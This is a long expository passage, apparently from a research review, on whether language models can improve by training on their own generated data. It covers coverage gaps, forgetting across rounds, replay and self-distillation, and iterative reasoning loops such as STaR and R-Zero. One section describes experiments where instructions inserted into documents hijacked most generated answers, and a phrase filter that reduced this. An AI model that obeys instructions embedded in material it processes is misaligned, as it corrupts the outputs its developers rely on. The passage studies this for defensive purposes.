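Knowledge can compound over rounds only if an improved model writes better training data than its predecessor. Kotha and colleagues tested this by changing the generator while keeping the student the same. For an 8-billion-parameter student learning from rephrasings, moving from a 3-billion-parameter generator to an 8-billion-parameter one added 3.8 points at the largest amount of data, and moving from there to a 70-billion-parameter generator added only 1.2 more.

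They then trained a generator on the documents before having it rephrase them, which is close to a second round of a loop that feeds the model documents. Its rephrasings were no more useful than the original model's. They attributed this to the simplicity of the task, since a model can rephrase a text in front of it without having been trained on it.

Simple arithmetic shows what this does to a loop. Suppose the first round raises the student's accuracy by g points, and each point of improvement in a generator is worth r points to the next student. If every round restarts from the original model and generates the same amount of data, the total gain approaches

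g + rg + r²g + ... = g / (1 − r).

With a first gain of 16.6 points and r = 0.1, the total gain never exceeds 18.4 points. With r = 0.5, it would approach 33 points. The result for the generator trained on the documents corresponds to an r near zero, which means that almost all of the total gain comes from the first round.

Accumulating the data doesn't avoid this. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the corpus doubles, the second of several equal batches brings that full gain, while the fifth brings only about a third of it. The original generator could also have written all five batches in a single round.

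Studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, also mostly find that a larger generator helps only up to a certain size. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), text from an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than text from a 3-billion one, but 70 billion brought no further gain and sometimes did harm. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the gains stopped at about 1 billion parameters, for models of up to 6.2 billion trained on the text.

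However, the benefit of a stronger generator depends on what it writes. Han and colleagues found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one improved results by 0.1% for question-answer pairs, but by 4.5% on average for rewritten documents. The larger generator helped most with a method in which it first devises its own strategies for studying the text, a task where ability can matter more than in rephrasing. So compounding is least likely in the simplest question-and-answer loop, and somewhat more likely where the generator has to plan or reason.

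SEAL's generator, by contrast, improved because its training rewarded the effect of its writing on the student. *Ask to Distill* (2026) found the same contrast with questions for teaching programming. Using the stronger teacher model to write the questions helped on two of three tests, but training the weaker student to write them by reinforcement learning worked better on all three. General ability and knowledge of the documents seem to matter less here than practice at the specific task. That practice needs a measure of success, which SEAL took from questions written by humans.

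A model can also learn more from a fixed set of documents without a stronger teacher. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a generator to write one document from a related one, using only the pretraining collection. Adding its output to the training data closed up to 60% of the gap to a model trained on unlimited fresh text. This gain from self-written data comes from connections between documents that ordinary training had missed, and the collection contains a limited number of them.

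Kotha and colleagues also show that success depends on the test. When their model rephrased *Gray's Anatomy* and other textbooks, its score on the anatomy questions in MMLU rose by at most 3.0 points, while retrieval from the same books added 12.6. The QuALITY questions are about the specific texts in that dataset, whereas the MMLU questions were not written for these textbooks. A loop that does well on questions about its own documents may therefore teach the model much less about the subject in general.

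### What the generator leaves out

A model can learn a fact from generated questions only if at least one of them covers it. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced tens of thousands of generated questions and requests back to the passages that supported them. They examined the data before any training, so their figures describe the training data and don't measure what a model would learn from it.

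The share of the text that supported at least one answer grew quickly and then flattened. After 65,000 items about a set of clinical documents, 14% to 24% of the text had not supported any answer, while the generator used other passages repeatedly. Asking for summaries, applications or creative uses instead of plain questions helped only partly, because the different prompts tended to produce items about the same passages. For the clinical set, 10% of the items from Qwen3-4B and 3% of those from the larger Qwen3-32B had no support in the documents.

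Layout as well as content influenced what the model asked about. It tended to ask about headings, tables and dense numbers. When the experimenters put a banner above an unremarkable paragraph calling it the most important passage, the share of questions that drew on that paragraph rose from 25% to 36%. Leftover web-page code was far more disruptive. When fragments of it were scattered through the documents, between half and 85% of questions were about the fragments, depending on the collection.

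More rounds won't fill these gaps if each new generator tends to skip the same material. In the rare-fact calculation, a fact was missing from the sample by chance, and a larger sample made that less likely. But a generator that consistently skips a paragraph will miss it in a large sample too. A document-fed loop still has an advantage over a closed one because the missing fact remains in the document.

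The remedy that worked best was to assign each question to a particular sentence instead of letting the generator choose what to ask about. When Alimaskina and colleagues did this, the share of questions about the web-page code fell from 62% to 18% on a set of research papers and from 53% to 17% on the clinical documents. Such questions may miss facts that span several sentences, though. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) also found uneven coverage, in financial documents. To address this, it sampled passages in proportion to document length and had the generator write several questions at once on different facts.

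### Text that gives orders

A document can contain sentences that look like instructions, such as a refusal notice or a policy statement. A model writing questions and answers about the document should treat them as part of the text. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted 17 kinds of instruction into document passages and had six models write questions and answers about the passages. On average, 88% of the answers followed the inserted instruction instead of the task.

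The larger Qwen3 models were less safe when the task was to write a summary and the inserted text forbade one. The smallest model obeyed the insertion 26% of the time, the middle one 74% and the largest 95%. The smallest seems to have stayed on task mainly because it was too weak to follow the competing instruction.

Each of these answers would go into the training set as if it were information about the document. A self-check would probably miss many of them, because a model that rereads the passage is likely to obey it again. Removing suspicious sentences before they reach the generator is more promising. A simple filter for typical phrases cut the average from 88% to 13% and kept essentially all of the legitimate text. An instruction in unusual wording could still get past it.

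### When true facts lead to false answers

Even accurate training data can make a model less reliable. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) mixed questions whose answers a model already knew with questions whose answers were new to it. The model took much longer to learn the new answers. As it learned them, it gave more false answers about other things it had known, in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Filtering out the unfamiliar examples reduced the damage, but a loop meant to teach new facts can't use that remedy.

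*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of earlier ones, while it learned the new facts more slowly. The model was confidently wrong about the new individuals at first, and correcting this took many training steps. Mixing in old facts helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that several bridges opened in 1931 may start giving 1931 for other bridges.

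Varied training text may limit the problem. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarize the source texts from memory. When they requested longer summaries, the model trained on the raw documents mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added important true claims and only a few more false ones. However, the test covered only the documents the models had studied, not unrelated facts that the training might have disturbed.

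The side effect matters most if the model later writes its questions and answers without the source documents. With a document in its context, the model can copy a date from it even if its own memory has become less reliable. Without the document, it writes from memory, and its new false answers go directly into the next round's training data.

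## Experiments on whether early facts survive later rounds

Most of the document experiments end once the model has learned its documents. In a loop where each round starts from the previous round's weights, the model also has to retain the facts from round 1 through every later round. Later training can damage that knowledge even if all the new data is true.

Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the new fact. Let g<sub>new</sub> be the gradient of that loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), g<sub>old</sub> the gradient of the loss on an older fact, and η the size of the step. The loss on the older fact changes by about

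−η (g<sub>old</sub> · g<sub>new</sub>).

If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product in brackets is negative, so the loss on the older fact rises and the model becomes less likely to state it.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 80% to 1931 as the year the Halden Bridge opened, 5% to 1948 and 15% to all other years combined. It then trains on a true statement that a different bridge opened in 1948. Because the prompts for the two bridges are nearly the same, the update also makes 1948 twenty times as likely, relative to the other years, for the Halden Bridge. The probabilities become 41% for 1931, 51% for 1948 and 8% for the rest. The model now gives the wrong year, although the probability of 1931 relative to every year except 1948 is unchanged.

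A model can also run out of capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter. After they trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per parameter), it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss if a penalty discouraged changes to its English predictions. But twenty short facts use almost none of the capacity of a model with billions of parameters, so the losses in the experiments below probably come mostly from interference.

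### Passages learned one after another

Zweiger and colleagues tested forgetting in SEAL, their system that rewards a model for writing useful training text. They gave the model eight new passages in turn. For each passage, the model wrote training text, trained on it starting from the weights produced by the previous update, and then answered questions about the earlier passages from memory. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse completely. SEAL's reward did not discourage forgetting, because it scored each update only on the current passage.

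Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, got far worse results in a much longer test, which applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% for the original model, which had trained on none of them. The updates had therefore destroyed far more knowledge than they added. Even right after training on a passage, the model correctly answered only 13.7% of the questions about it on average.

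The training recipe may be part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the original model on all 100 passages at once, it still scored only 26.5%, slightly below its score before training. Joint training had worked much better in the experiment by Zweiger and colleagues, who used five lists of implications per passage instead of one.

### Twenty invented facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, their twenty invented facts one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new set of LoRA weights and merged it into the model. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen.

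To pass the strict marking, the model must use a fact as well as repeat it. For example, an invented metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question asks whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that only restates the melting rule passes the lenient marking, but the strict marking also requires the conclusion that the container would melt.

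The simplest method trained the model repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The other three methods were forms of distillation. The teacher was the model before it was trained on the current fact, and only the teacher had that fact in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote each answer once and the student trained on that saved text. In the two on-policy versions, the student wrote a new answer at every step and the teacher supplied probabilities for each word. The forward variant weighted differences between the two models' probabilities by the teacher's probabilities, and the reverse variant by the student's.

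| Training method for every fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1–19 after fact 20 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, the model kept 2.9% after repeated statements and 36.8% after varied examples.

The main limitation of these results as evidence about self-training is that another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the facts, the training examples and the test questions. The 46% therefore reflects what a small model retains from a much more capable model's examples. The distillation results, which are all lower, come closer to a self-training loop because Qwen3-4B wrote the answers itself, though still in response to Claude's prompts.

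Claude's examples also didn't depend on what Qwen3-4B had forgotten, so the experiment can't show how much the gaps and mistakes in self-written data would add to the loss.

### The later data matters more than the earlier data

The varied examples might have helped by making the model store each fact more firmly, or by doing less damage to the facts it had already learned. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then the same ten later facts, choosing the kind of training for the first fact and for the later facts independently. They repeated this for 24 first facts. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

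| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first one by 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the first fact had no clear effect on its retention (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). Even if a developer prepares round 1 carefully, the model may therefore forget its facts if round 4 trains on narrow data.

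Variety may not be the only reason that training on different examples preserved more of the early facts. Training 24 times on one sentence changed the weights more than training on 24 different examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't equalise the size of the updates. Training on repeated statements with smaller updates might also have preserved more of the early facts.

### Lost from the answers but not from the probabilities

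In the bridge example, the model came to favor a different answer even though its support for the old year had not weakened. O'Neill and colleagues found signs of the same thing. They tracked the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. For facts that had been taught by repeated statements and that the model could no longer answer any question about, it kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when it learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained content from a fact the model had learned later.

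This suggests that the model could no longer produce many of these facts but still retained some trace of them. The evidence is indirect, because a raised probability for one sentence doesn't prove that further training or prompting could bring the answer back.

Teaching with varied examples preserved the most facts, but it also reduced the model's general performance. After the model had learned twenty facts in sequence this way, its average on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still use a fact placed in its prompt fairly well, although its accuracy on invented facts that it had never trained on fell from 83.3% to 73.9%.

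### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to mix earlier material into each new round, which researchers call replay or rehearsal. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested replay with far more facts in *In-Cell Learning*. They first taught a small Qwen3 model four sets of 500 facts in sequence, without replaying the earlier sets.

| After learning | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Facts recalled in total, approximately |
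|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 50.9% | | | | 255 |
| Set 2 | 33.5% | 42.7% | | | 381 |
| Set 3 | 19.9% | 17.5% | 35.8% | | 366 |
| Set 4 | 15.7% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 29.7% | 385 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows that knowledge stopped accumulating after the second set. The model kept learning new facts, but it lost old ones about as fast.

In a sequence of six sets, the model kept 84.8% of its original recall of the first set when training used replay, which adds a sample of the earlier material to each new set. Without replay, it kept 19.3%. At the end, the model trained with replay recalled about 930 of all 3,000 facts (31.0%), compared with fewer than 400 without replay, which is roughly the level at which the four-set sequence had stalled.

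Liu and colleagues' results depend partly on an unusual restriction. They let each weight move only within the narrow interval that rounds to the same 4-bit value, so that the published model file stayed recoverable. Each update used up some of that room, which partly explains why the model learned less from each new set. When they periodically re-rounded the weights to restore the room and kept replaying old facts, an 8-billion-parameter model could recall about 60% of the facts from six sets at the end. It kept at least 93% of its original recall on every earlier set, but its recall of newly taught sets still fell by about half over the sequence. The sets came from one generator and shared a template, which makes them easier to learn than six unrelated collections.

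### Letting the model write the replay data

A developer doesn't always have the old data. Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. Before each new task they froze a copy of the current model, sampled text from it, and penalised the model in training for departing from the copy's predictions on that text:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(frozen copy, current model).

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A tiny model learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Ordinary training made it completely forget the earlier tasks, but replaying its own samples prevented any forgetting.

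They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to write code in a language for designing computer chips. The penalty prevented nearly all the decline on general tests, and the model's own samples worked as well as text from another model's training collection. When they used that collection as ordinary training text instead, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because it also had to learn a new kind of text.

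So self-written text can protect old abilities as well as erode them. But it protects only what appears in the samples, and a rare fact may not appear. The penalty also holds predictions in place whether or not they are right, so it would preserve old mistakes as much as old facts.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that fine-tuning on question-answer pairs with short answers can make a model worse at following instructions. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 such pairs. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM3-3B, rose by 21 points on the new biomedical questions but fell from 71% to 9% on an instruction-following test. When asked to write a letter in lowercase, it wrote a single sentence that included a capital letter. Across the models, the typical response on that test shrank from 190 words to 20.

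Scores on MMLU barely changed, because Shi and colleagues graded it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. A developer who tracked only MMLU scores would have missed the damage.

To reduce the loss of general ability, Shi and colleagues had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then kept the new model close to those answers during training. The average decline on five general tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. When the replay text was sampled without instructions, as Marek and colleagues do, the decline was 9.2 points. The replay text should therefore resemble the situations in which the ability matters. Shi and colleagues tested only one round of learning, so it is unknown whether the protection lasts over several rounds.

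### Restarting on the whole pool

Liu and colleagues restarted from the original weights and trained on all the data together instead of in sequence. The resulting model recalled 61.2% of the 3,000 facts, twice as many as after sequential training with replay and about five times as many as after sequential training without it. Since the facts were the same, this is strong evidence that training in sequence caused most of the loss.

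Facts that a model learns together can interfere with each other. SEAL's accuracy was slightly lower when a model learned 200 passages jointly than when it learned only one, and Zweiger and colleagues attribute the drop to this interference.

Restarting also requires the developer to keep all the data and train on a growing pool. If each of ten rounds adds one batch and every round restarts on everything so far, the developer trains on 55 batches instead of 10. Replaying a sample takes less compute, and a developer could combine the two by restarting only every few rounds. None of these experiments tested that combination with data the model wrote itself.

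### Training on the model's own attempts

O'Neill and colleagues found that distillation preserved more facts when the student model wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with fine-tuning on supplied answers in mathematics, science and tool use. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their general ability.

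They explain this with a toy task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever even answers the network already tends to give. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary correct label, such as "2", changes the network's predictions more to reach the same score. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from changing the predictions less, which on-policy training tends to do.

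In that toy task, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across its models and methods, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

This approach can help less with new facts than with new skills. If a model was never trained on text about the metal Zorvathine, it won't produce the right answer by chance, so there is no correct answer for a reward to strengthen. Any method that teaches the fact must also substantially change the model's predictions about the metal.

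Self-distillation avoids the first problem by showing the information to the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the model as the teacher and showed it an example answer. They then trained the model to match the teacher's probabilities on the model's own attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another, and kept its performance on each. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found less forgetting with on-policy self-distillation than with fine-tuning on the teacher's saved answers.

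Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025. Under strict marking, it answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. This shows that the model learned the facts better, but they taught the facts in a single round, so they didn't test whether the facts would survive later rounds.

Self-distillation did less well in the other comparisons. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, it halved the general decline, from 28.1 points to 14.2, but the models gained only 8.5 points on the new facts instead of 15.2. In the sequence of twenty facts, it also retained less than fine-tuning on varied examples. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because the method needs a teacher that can make good use of its prompt, and these two experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Shenfeld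 and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. Training with self-distillation also takes about four times as long.

### Keeping the updates apart

If facts interfere because they share weights, giving each update its own weights should help. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with memory layers, which consist of many separate slots, and changes only a few slots for each update. The model learned new facts, and its scores on Natural Questions and school mathematics fell much less than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged reasoning. These scores measure whether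 the models kept what they knew before the updates, not whether they still remember the tenth new fact after learning the hundredth.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether keeping updates separate protects earlier facts. They added a penalty that pushed each new set of LoRA weights to respond to different directions in the model's activations than earlier sets did. The penalty cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as a gain. The overlap was under 1% even without the penalty, so it was probably not the main source of interference.

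LoRA alone also offers limited protection. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, it halved the general decline but cut the gain on new facts by two thirds.

### Letting the model choose where to store a passage

Wang and colleagues trained a model, SCoL, to choose which of its own layers to update. For each passage, it selects up to ten of its 28 layers, and only those are trained on the passage. During training, SCoL tries ten selections per passage and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is accuracy on the new passage minus the average drop in accuracy on earlier ones. People wrote the questions used to calculate this reward, as they did for SEAL.

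| Method, over 100 passages | Accuracy right after learning a passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always training the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL's procedure, and rewarding retention clearly helped. However, a fixed rule to train the last ten layers preserved almost exactly as much, so learning which layers to train mainly improved how well the model took in each new passage. Every figure in the last column is below the 28.2% that the original model scored without any training on the passages, so even the best of these methods left the model knowing less about the 100 passages than when it started.

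Training SCoL for longer didn't reliably help. After two rounds of training, the layer selector produced more than 80 different layer lists for 100 passages. After four rounds, one version produced only 33 and another only 5. In a variant that chose among smaller parts of each layer, one version's accuracy on newly learned passages fell from 35% to 7% in the third round.

### How long the tests ran

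These experiments differ greatly in length and in who wrote the training text.

| Remedy | Longest sequence tested | Source of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Varied examples | 20 facts | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| On-policy distillation of facts | 20 facts | the current model's answers to Claude's prompts |
| Self-distillation of skills | 3 skills | the current model's attempts, guided by existing examples |
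| Separating LoRA updates | 20 facts | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Replay of stored facts | 6 sets of 500 facts | a fixed collection |
| Replay of the model's own samples | 4 toy tasks | fixed new tasks, with replay text from the current model |
| Replay of answers to general instructions | 1 set of facts | fixed questions and answers, with replay text from the original model |
| Choosing which layers to train | 100 passages | a separate model trained with SEAL |

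The current model wrote both the questions and the answers about earlier material only in the toy tasks. In those tasks, a rule such as addition determines every answer, so a model that has learned the rule can write correct examples indefinitely. A model that forgets a fact, such as the year a bridge opened, has no rule for working it out again.

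## Training runs that try to improve reasoning round after round

Reasoning problems differ from forgotten facts because a model that gets a sum wrong may get it right on another attempt. A filter can pick out the correct attempts, and training on them can make correct answers more frequent. The best-known attempts at repeated self-improvement therefore use mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check many of the answers.

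### Keeping the solutions that reach a known answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early training loop of this kind. They had questions and correct answers but almost no worked solutions. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning for every question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on it, and had the trained model try all the questions again.

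Progress stops when the model no longer solves any new questions, because a question it always fails never enters the training data. To avoid this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint before adding the example to the training data. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. Without them, the model mostly had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right.

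On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The model did much worse on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds without hints, then to 10.7% after ten more rounds with hints.

Keeping only the reasoning that reaches a known answer is a weak check when the model can guess that answer. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, it guesses right on another 12%, so 23% of the reasoning that passes this filter is unsound. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to collect more solutions, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the trained models performed worse. In the addition task, the written working eventually became meaningless.

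Singh and colleagues ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH. They kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and trained the original model on those solutions. The largest model scored 41.0% on unseen problems after round 2 and 41.9% after round 3.

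On programming problems, where unit tests checked the answers, most of the gain came in round 1, and accuracy on new problems fell in round 2. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both subjects. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since every round reused the same problems and the programming set had only 2,342.

They also checked whether one larger round would have done as well. The original model wrote three times as many solutions to the MATH problems, and one round of training on them gave 40.3%, 1.6 points less than three rounds. That is a small difference when each result comes from a single run, especially as another of their tests gave slightly lower accuracy with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000, which they attributed to random variation in training.

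### Losses that a higher score can hide

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that as repeated self-training raised models' benchmark scores, the models could also give less varied answers and do worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners* (2025) also found that models reasoned better on the tasks they were trained on but worse on others, and attributed the difference to memorisation.

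ReST-EM seems to have avoided most of this. For every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tried, the trained PaLM 2 model was more likely than the original to get a MATH problem right at least once, though its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. When the most common of 64 answers was used, the trained model got 48.8% of problems right, compared with 44.0% for the original. Accuracy didn't fall much on any of 23 other difficult tasks. Restarting from the original model each round probably helped, because it kept the final model only one round of training away from the original.

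The model's confidence may also come to match its accuracy less closely. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR's kind of training as often carrying a "high calibration cost". Overconfidence is tolerable when the loop has an answer key, but it lets more wrong answers through when the loop filters by the model's own confidence.

Adding more correct solutions can also stop helping. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own correct solutions to a fixed set of 3,000 problems. The model scored 35.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after training on 8,000 solutions, but only 30.0% after training on 10,000, the same as before training. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop is fewer than two problems, but accuracy also peaked and then fell on most of the other tests.

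Chen and colleagues think the model's performance suffered because its training data contained no examples of mistakes being corrected. They took failed attempts, cut them off halfway and had the model continue from there until some continuations reached the right answer. They then trained the model only on the continuations. With 6,000 examples, it scored 37.5% on the competition, against 34.7% when trained on ordinary correct solutions. They ran only one round, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would last over repeated rounds.

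### When the model writes the questions too

R-Zero, which relies on the majority-vote labels described earlier, trains two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver gets a reward for matching its own most common answer. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, so the questions tend to get harder as the solver improves. The most common answer is also more likely to be wrong on harder questions.

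Wei and colleagues measured the effect in a loop much like R-Zero, using Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After each round, they had the solver answer 200 of the challenger's questions 12 times each and compared the majority answers with answers that people had verified. The majority answers were correct for 83% of questions in round 1 and 65% in round 5. Harder questions probably explain part of the drop, because the test questions seem to have changed from round to round.

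The solver's scores on standard tests fell much less than the accuracy of its labels. In a version with a somewhat stricter filter, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 63.4% to 69.5% by round 3, then slipped to 68.0% by round 7. A model trained on many wrong labels can therefore still score above its starting point for several rounds.

Wei and colleagues tried to slow the decline by having the challenger write questions that target the solver's weak points. After each round, a separate 4-billion-parameter model compares a failed attempt with one that matched the label and records the first difference in their reasoning. The challenger then bases some of its next questions on the most frequent causes of failure and writes the rest without this guidance.

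One recorded cause of wrong answers was failing to check solutions against the original equation. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x = 3 and x = −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation. Asked for the sum of the solutions, the solver first answered 1. After practice on similar questions, it rejected −2 and answered 3.

On the round-5 questions, targeted practice raised label accuracy from 65% to 72%. Requiring the most common answer to have a clear lead over the runner-up raised it further, to 75%. With 200 questions, those gains amount to 14 and 6 questions, so the second could easily be chance. With diagnosis, the mathematics average peaked higher and later, at 72.3% in round 5, but still fell to 71.4% by round 7.

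This loop had some outside help. The diagnosing model, unlike the solver, had been trained to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues used 600 human-labelled questions to pick the best round of each run. The loop also counts a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers agree with one another, even though the solver may be making the same mistake each time.

### Do outside materials help these loops?

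Other systems use more direct input from outside the model. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Absolute Zero writes programming tasks and checks them by running Python. *SPICE*, described earlier, builds questions from documents. Wei and colleagues compare all of these on Qwen3-8B-Base.

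| System | Outside help during training | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of four general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 63.4% | 33.2% |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 66.4% | 35.9% |
| R-Zero | none | 67.8% | 36.2% |
| *SPICE* | documents | 67.9% | 36.5% |
| R-Few | human examples | 69.7% | 36.9% |
| Diagnosis-guided practice | a 4-billion-parameter diagnosing model | 72.3% | 38.8% |

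Every system improved on the original model, but the amount of outside help doesn't predict their ranking well. R-Zero had no outside help and matched *SPICE*, though on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base *SPICE* was three points ahead in mathematics. Absolute Zero's low ranking is weak evidence about how well interpreters work as judges, because the system trained on code and most of these tests are mathematics. Wei and colleagues took several of the scores from another paper, so differences of about a point mean little.

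The systems also differ in how soon they stop improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026), in which a model writes questions and learns to answer them with a search engine, gained most in the first round or so and little or nothing later. *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images as well as text, was still improving in round 5.

Labels don't always get worse either. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), label accuracy rose over three rounds while the loop moved on to harder questions. The loop starts from a small set of human-labelled questions and labels others from an existing pool. The result fits the theory of gradual self-labelling, in which errors grow more slowly when the starting model is good and each step is small.

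### On-Policy Self-Training over twenty rounds

The loop built by Sick and colleagues at Google and Ulm University needs no questions or answers from people. The model writes questions from topic names, filters them by how much its own answers agree, and learns from a teacher that is given the candidate answer as a hint. The weights of both the student and the teacher carry over between rounds. The model writes new questions each round, and the loop removes any that duplicate earlier ones.

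The main run used only 285 generated questions a round, or about 2,000 over seven rounds. The table shows how Gemma 4 E2B, the smaller of the two Google models tested, did on MMLU when it had to answer without reasoning first.

| Rounds of training | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.1% |
| 7 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% |

Accuracy stopped rising after round 7 but didn't collapse. The 1.5-point drop is less than twice the variation between random seeds, so it may not be real. But the 10.2-point gain was measured at the best of these stopping points. A developer without an answer key couldn't have known to stop there, and Sick and colleagues leave a stopping rule that needs no labels to future work.

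The slowly changing teacher was essential. When the teacher instead copied the student's latest weights at every step, the model reached only 38.1%. The filters mattered less, since the model still reached 42.7% with both switched off.

Sick and colleagues also tested how errors affect the loop by turning off the filters and replacing three quarters of the candidate answers with wrong ones. The model scored 40.8%, still 3.3 points above the original model. Plain fine-tuning on the same kind of corrupted data gave 33.1%, 4.4 points below the original.

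A run with no hints reached 40.6%, so most of the planted errors may have had no effect on the teacher. That is reassuring about errors that the model rates as unlikely, but not about mistakes it makes with high confidence, because the teacher makes them too.

### New knowledge or easier access to old knowledge?

The model is very unlikely to have learned thousands of facts from its own questions, even though its score rose by 10.2 points on MMLU, which contains many factual questions. The original model already scored 69.9% when it could reason before answering. Training raised that figure by only 1.2 points, and the trained model's immediate answers were still far less accurate than the original model's reasoned ones.

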